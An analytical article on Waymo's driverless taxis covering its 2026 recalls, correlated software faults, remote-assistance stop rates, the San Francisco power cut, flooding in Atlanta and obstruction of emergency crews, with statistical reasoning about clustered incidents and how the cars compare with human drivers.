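The second recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Unlike the freeway recall, it followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

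### Signs, cones and gestures

Most of these recalls involved faults in handling temporary changes to the rules of the road, such as a school bus extending its stop arm, cones closing a lane that was on the map, or an officer giving directions that contradicted a traffic light. These faults have little to do with the skills that improve Waymo's results in the crash comparisons, such as braking early or noticing a car that is about to run a red light.

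Better sensors would solve only part of this. A Waymo that had stopped for a school bus had detected it, but drove on because the software prioritized getting out of the way. Some cars entered freeway closures because they were avoiding something else. In these cases the software had two sensible rules and applied the wrong one. Engineers can change which rule takes priority, but each change may cause errors in another situation. The school bus fault began with a change to how the cars predict the behavior of others.

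When an officer at an intersection tells a human driver to wait, the driver knows the instruction still applies if a truck passes between them. The software also has to keep following the instruction for as long as the officer would want, even when nothing in view still indicates it.

Such situations are rare for any one car, but the fleet drives around 6 million miles a week, so a situation that comes up once in a million miles will occur about six times a week. Waymo's tests before each release have to cover these situations, and its record of fixes suggests that they don't cover them well enough. After the June recall, the safety researcher Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the failures called into question how Waymo validates its quick fixes. He also asked why Waymo had not treated those fixes as recalls from the start, since it later acknowledged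 the faults as safety defects.

Koopman's criticism has become stronger since then, because closed-lane entries happened about as often in October and early November as in the spring, despite a substantial remedy in June. Waymo spent almost six weeks on that remedy, kept the cars off freeways while it worked, and changed both software and operations. The new entries may have had new causes, since "construction zone" covers many kinds of scenes. But if so, fixing the causes of past entries is a poor guide to whether the cars will handle the next closure safely.

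### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars share their software, so they are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. In 2023, two of them hit the same towed pickup truck several minutes apart. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent because drivers have different experience and habits, so if one misreads a road closure, the next will probably get it right.

If human drivers mistakenly enter a closed lane one time in 100, and 50 of them pass each closure, there will be an average of one mistaken entry for every two closures, and five at the same closure would be very unlikely. If 50 driverless cars pass each closure instead, and their software always misreads the layout of one closure in 100, the average is the same. But all 50 cars will drive in among the workers at that one closure, and none will enter the other 99.

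Of the 24 known times Waymo cars entered freeway work zones in 2026, 15 happened on three days, with five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. An average rate would mislead a road crew about the danger, because on most nights no Waymo drives through the cones and on a few nights several do.

Clustering also means that the entries provide less statistical information than their number suggests. If events come in clusters of sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent events is:

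Effective number = (sum of m)² ÷ (sum of m²)

If entries on the same day are treated as one cluster, and the eight from October 1 to November 6 as separate, the 24 entries carry roughly as much information about the entry rate as 6 independent events (24² ÷ 92). The margin of error for the estimated rate is therefore about twice what it would be if all 24 entries were independent.

Clustering is probably a much smaller problem for Waymo's crash rates. Most injury crashes depend on what another road user does at a particular moment, and two Waymos rarely encounter the same person making the same mistake. The towed truck is the only case in the recall filings where two Waymos clearly hit the same object.

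Faults that cars share matter more as the fleet grows. When Waymo had 444 cars spread over a few cities, perhaps only one would have come across a confusing road closure in an evening, but with more than 1,200 in the Bay Area alone, many can reach it before anyone notices. Waymo can reduce this risk by closing a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car gets into trouble there, but only if staff find out before the next car arrives.

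Shared software also limits what a regulator can do. Every Waymo car has the same fault, so the DMV had to choose between restricting all of them and restricting none, whereas the authorities can take one dangerous human driver off the road and leave the rest alone.

Waymo can update its whole fleet in about two weeks. It installed the school bus update in 3,067 cars in 12 days and the freeway update in 3,871 cars in 13 days. No education campaign could change how all human drivers behave around school buses that quickly. But an update can also spread a new fault to every car, as the release that caused the school bus problem did.

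### The missing comparison with human drivers

The best argument in Waymo's favor is that, as far as the public record shows, its cars hit no one when they entered closed freeway lanes 24 times and passed school buses at least 25 times. Waymo argues that its cars' sensors and ability to avoid pedestrians keep working while a car passes a bus, which makes the pass less dangerous than one by a driver who never noticed the bus.

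That argument is reasonable but incomplete. A child can come out from behind a bus too late for any driver to stop, much as the girl in Santa Monica came out from between two vehicles. There are also too few of these incidents to show that the danger is small. With no collisions in 24 independent entries, the risk of a collision could still be as high as 12 percent per entry, by the same 95 percent standard used for deaths. If the entries amount to only about six independent ones, the limit is nearly 40 percent. The true risk is probably far below either figure, but the lack of collisions so far isn't enough to show that.

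A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody has a comparable count for human drivers. People also pass school buses and drive into closed lanes, and if they hit nothing, their mistakes usually go unrecorded. According to the NTSB, five human drivers passed the same bus on January 12, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting. One bus stop in Austin can't establish a general rate, especially since investigators chose it because a Waymo had gone past. But it makes it doubtful that Waymo's cars are worse than ordinary drivers at stopping for school buses.

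A proper comparison of Waymo and human drivers would need the number of times each met a stopped school bus. Austin's 19 passes would be 1.9 percent of 1,000 encounters but 0.019 percent of 100,000. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in December 2025. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the filing gives no rate for either Waymo or human drivers. The cameras on Austin's buses record human drivers who fail to stop, so the school district has some of the data needed.

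Even a favorable comparison with human drivers would not settle what regulators should do. A school district can reasonably expect a taxi company to obey a law that many drivers ignore, particularly after the company has said it fixed the problem. The DMV issued its order because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working and the earlier corrections had failed. It did not claim that Waymo was worse than human drivers on freeways.

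## Stalled cars and remote assistance

Waymo's cars stopped and received help from remote staff 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. That is about once every 205 miles. Such stops can make a passenger late or hold up a fire engine.

### How a stopped car gets help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares a car's request for remote assistance to phoning a friend. Staff see the car's camera images and data from its other sensors, and the software checks their reply against the sensor data. According to Changing Lanes, if the two don't match, the software can send another question or reject the advice and keep the car where it is.

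In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance operates the car's controls. Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The difference matters most when the connection fails, because a remotely driven car then has no driver, while a Waymo can still drive itself without remote advice. Companies including Waymo told the senator's office that a car will typically pull off the road if it can't reach its staff in time. The CPUC notes that cars making such safety stops sometimes do so in an active traffic lane.

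If advice doesn't get the car moving, Waymo sends its Roadside Assistance team. Waymo says on a help page that someone in a yellow safety vest will arrive "within a few minutes" and drive the passenger to the destination. Waymo tells passengers to stay belted while they wait, though they may get out. Its support staff can now also arrange a replacement car, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

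### Who answers

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer declined to say how many remote staff the company had, Futurism reported. Later that month, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, although staff respond to requests and don't watch particular cars between requests.

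An Event Response Team based entirely in the US handles harder tasks, such as coordinating with emergency crews and managing the aftermath of a crash. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, and Waymo was the only one of the seven companies questioned by Markey's office that used overseas staff. The overseas assistants must have a local driver's license but don't need an American one. Waymo says it checks all its assistants' driving and criminal records and tests them for drugs and color blindness.

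The median one-way delay between car and assistant is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent threshold for remote advice. A car at 30 mph travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, so the delay would matter a lot to someone steering it. It matters much less when the car is stopped and the assistant needs a few seconds to study the scene anyway.

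Wrong answers from remote assistants are probably a bigger risk than slow ones. A Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026 because an assistant gave it a wrong answer. The possible causes Markey's office asked about, a slow connection and the lack of a US license, both seem unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus's stop arms were still out.

The case also makes Waymo's assurance that its software can reject bad advice less convincing. The car requests help when the software has low confidence in its own reading of a situation, so the software often has little evidence for rejecting a mistaken answer.

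In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance program. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days on site and confirmed that the program followed best practices from AVSC, an industry consortium. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has sensible procedures and follows them, but weaker evidence about results, because the announcement gave no error rate, response time or maximum workload. By mid-January, staff had given the wrong answer in Austin and fallen far behind during a power cut in San Francisco.

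### One stop every 205 miles

The table compares two quarters in California. The second-quarter total is an estimate based on Hubbard's rate and the mileage compiled by Platform Aeronaut.

| California | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-assistance stops | about 138,000 | 161,824 |
| Stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Stops per 100 rides | 3.3 | 4.0 |

A stop counts as a "stoppage event" under the CPUC's rules if the car can't proceed without outside help and stays still for a minimum time. Companies must report fleet totals for such stops of at least 30 seconds, and details of each one that lasts at least two minutes. Ordinary waits at red lights or for passengers don't count, but if a car stops at a red light and then needs help to leave, the event begins when the car first stopped.

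Hubbard's total probably follows the 30-second rule. If so, it leaves out questions that staff answered more quickly or while the car was still moving. It may also include some stops where the car didn't need help. Waymo argues that without an expert review of each case, nobody can be certain whether the car needed the advice.

The average Waymo car in California needs help a little less than once a day, assuming a fleet of about 2,100. There are 4 stops for every 100 rides, but passengers experience only some of them because the cars are empty for almost half their miles. If stops are spread evenly over all miles, about one ride in 50 includes one, or about two a year for someone who rides twice a week.

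Hubbard infers from the steady rate that the need for remote help depends on miles driven rather than rides given. The cars drove most of the additional miles in the third quarter without passengers, so empty cars seem to need help about as often as occupied ones. The cars show no sign of needing less remote help over time, though two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

The stop rate is a poor measure of danger. Between the same two quarters, Waymo's collisions per mile in California fell sharply while stops per mile didn't change. In the Austin school bus case, the danger began when the stopped car moved.

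How much trouble a stop causes depends on where it happens and how long it lasts. Forty seconds on a quiet street is a minor nuisance, but five minutes across a fire station's driveway could lead to a death. When the CPUC was writing its reporting rules, Waymo, Cruise and Zoox asked it to collect data only on cars that staff had to retrieve in person, while San Francisco officials saw value in reports of every request for help. The commission settled on the time thresholds. For each stop of two minutes or more, companies must report whether the car blocked a traffic lane, bike lane, crosswalk, transit vehicle or emergency crew, and how the stop ended.

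Details of individual stops would measure disruption much better, but they are mostly hidden. According to Platform Aeronaut, Waymo's public file of these stops has only one row for each quarter from early 2025 through March 2026. One of those quarters included the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times in a single day. The single row is evidently a placeholder for data that Waymo has withheld as confidential.

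Complaints are a rough measure of how often people found the service bad enough to report. Waymo received 13.0 complaints per 100,000 California trips in the last quarter of 2025, down from about 15 in the previous quarter, according to Robotaxi Tracker. Trips grew so quickly that the number of complaints still rose, from about 400 to 490. Hubbard reports that complaints increased again in the third quarter of 2026, even as collisions fell.

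The complaint rate combines CPUC categories ranging from safety and blocked lanes to wheelchair access and customer service. It includes complaints from both passengers and other members of the public, but a driver stuck behind a Waymo is less likely than a passenger to know where to complain. The rate is therefore a better measure of changes in passengers' experience than of the burden on everyone else.

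### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes videos of Waymos stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes also sends remote staff a request to confirm that the car can go.

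According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed them the next day, except in areas still without power. The surge in requests came five hours into the outage, shortly after sunset, and Waymo did not explain the timing.

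Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 long stops, almost two per car. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most about 60 cases. Waymo points out that some of the stops were caused by ordinary traffic delays or by congestion from the outage, not by dark signals.

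To see how the delays could grow so fast, suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If 80 arrive each minute, most cars get an answer almost immediately. If 150 arrive, the queue grows by 50 every minute, so after ten minutes 500 cars are waiting and the last will wait another five minutes. Each waiting car can also block others, which then need help too.

In normal traffic, cars usually run into trouble for unrelated reasons, so requests for remote assistance arrive fairly steadily, and a larger fleet makes their number more predictable relative to the average. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, and the number affected rises with the size of the fleet. Waymo could have enough staff for every ordinary day and still have far too few during a power cut.

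Waymo says its staff contact passengers when the software detects an interrupted trip. One passenger, an engineer named Riva, told Fortune (2025) that he spent about three minutes trying to reach passenger support, gave up because so many others were calling, and walked the rest of the way.

Waymo has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. This second change is more important because it reduces the staff's workload.

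A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo's changes would help if the main problem was dark traffic lights, but an earthquake could also block roads and damage the mobile network that connects cars to staff. Waymo has incident managers on duty around the clock, with more than 100 specialists available to support them. They can suspend service and recall the cars, but cars stuck in a jam can't leave, as in the San Francisco gridlock of July 2026.

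San Diego's transit agency cited the power cut in a protest to the CPUC against Waymo's expansion, arguing that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks. Commission staff ruled that this was not valid grounds for a protest, because the state DMV oversees the cars' safety on public roads. But they had already asked Waymo in May how it would protect passengers during major disruptions, and they approved the expansion only after it answered.

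### Floods in Atlanta

On flooded roads, Waymo's cars could keep driving when they should have stopped, almost the opposite of the problem in San Francisco, where they stopped unnecessarily. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service in 2026 after its cars had trouble with floods, according to Claims Journal. Its May recall addressed the failure to stop for flooded lanes.

Remote assistance offers little protection against this kind of fault, because a car requests help only when its software detects a possible problem, and these cars did not treat the water as a reason to stop. Waymo's interim limits on driving make the cars safer but the service less dependable in heavy rain, when many people most want a taxi.

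Most of the usual statistics also leave out suspensions of service. Parked cars don't record stoppages, and a customer who finds the service closed probably never makes a request that could be counted as failed. The December power cut and the storms of November 2026 together closed the Bay Area service for about three days. Counting only those two interruptions, the service was available about 99 percent of the time over the year. Human drivers would usually avoid flooded roads too, but a city's human drivers don't all stop working when one company suspends service.

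### Emergency crews

San Francisco officials had complained about robotaxis blocking traffic before Waymo received permission in 2023 to charge for rides throughout the city, and they kept complaining as the fleet grew. The city's fire chief said Waymos now frequently block fire station exits, according to AI Directory. Austin police said the cars often don't respond to officers' hand signals, and officials there described a driverless car that held up an ambulance for about two minutes.

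A firefighter can shout at a human driver to move, but when a Waymo is in the way, someone has to contact the company, explain the situation and wait for staff to find a solution. Calls from San Francisco's traffic management center to Waymo about stuck cars have lasted about 20 minutes on average, according to Futurism, which drew on records obtained by Fast Company. These calls presumably concern the worst cases, so a typical stop is far shorter. But they also take up city staff's time, which Waymo's own data don't include.

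Emergency responders sometimes move the car themselves. After a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer got into a Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). This fallback requires an officer who knows how to move the car and has time to do it during an emergency. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 emergency responders.

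Waymo's account of the San Francisco power cut shows how hard it is to count these obstructions. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the CPUC on January 9, 2026, that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed the number of stops and said it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. Two is the minimum number of obstructions, because this count would miss any fire engine that squeezed past a stalled car or took another street.

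In July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. He described cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke or flashing lights. The letter shows that complaints aren't limited to San Francisco and Austin, but it covers several companies and gives no rate, so it can't be used to compare Waymo with other companies or with human drivers. Waymo's November recall over manual traffic control addressed one of the causes.

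Better remote assistance could shorten many of these obstructions, but preventing them requires the software to recognize an emergency scene early, because a car that has stopped in front of a fire station is already in the way when it contacts remote assistance.

### Whether the cars are autonomous

Some critics argue that a car that relies on remote staff isn't really driving itself. Markey's office argues more moderately that frequent help would undermine companies' claims of autonomy, and it criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their staff intervene. The California figures now partly show how often Waymo's staff do so, although they probably leave out short requests.

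Waymo replies that its staff give advice and the software does the driving. The extreme claim, that people secretly drive the cars, is practically impossible given Waymo's staffing figures. In February 2026, the fleet covered more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. At an average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 cars would be moving at any moment. Even if all 70 people on duty were constantly busy, they could attend to only 4 percent of the moving cars, or 7 percent if the average speed were 25 mph.

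In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman suggests that a Waymo might count as a Level 2 system for a few tens of seconds while it receives help, then return to Level 4. The official definitions allow a car to change levels during a trip. He also argues that a person who provides even one input that the car needs can count as a driver without having an accelerator.

Changing Lanes takes the opposite view and compares the staff to air traffic controllers, who guide pilots but don't fly the planes. Both descriptions are partly right. While an assistant answers a question, the software still watches for pedestrians and operates the brakes, which a Level 2 system would leave partly to the human. But in the Austin school bus case, a person made a driving decision when they judged whether the car had to stay stopped, and the car acted on it.

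Whether that person was "driving" depends on how the word is defined. The definition could have serious legal consequences, including for who needs an American driver's license and who is responsible for a mistake, but it would not change how often the cars need help or how long they block the road.

As the fleet grows, staffing levels can show how much the cars depend on remote staff. At February's ratio of 43 cars per person, Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 remote staff on duty at any time. If Waymo manages with 150 and cars don't wait longer for answers than they do now, the software will have become much more independent. Waiting times matter because Waymo could also reduce its staff by leaving cars stuck for longer.

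If Waymo's cars still make 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles and mileage per car holds steady, a fleet of 20,000 would make about 130,000 stops a week, compared with roughly 30,000 at the recent national mileage. Many more stops would block someone, even if the average stop was no worse than today. Another large power cut would test whether Waymo's changes work when several times as many cars reach intersections with dead traffic lights at once.
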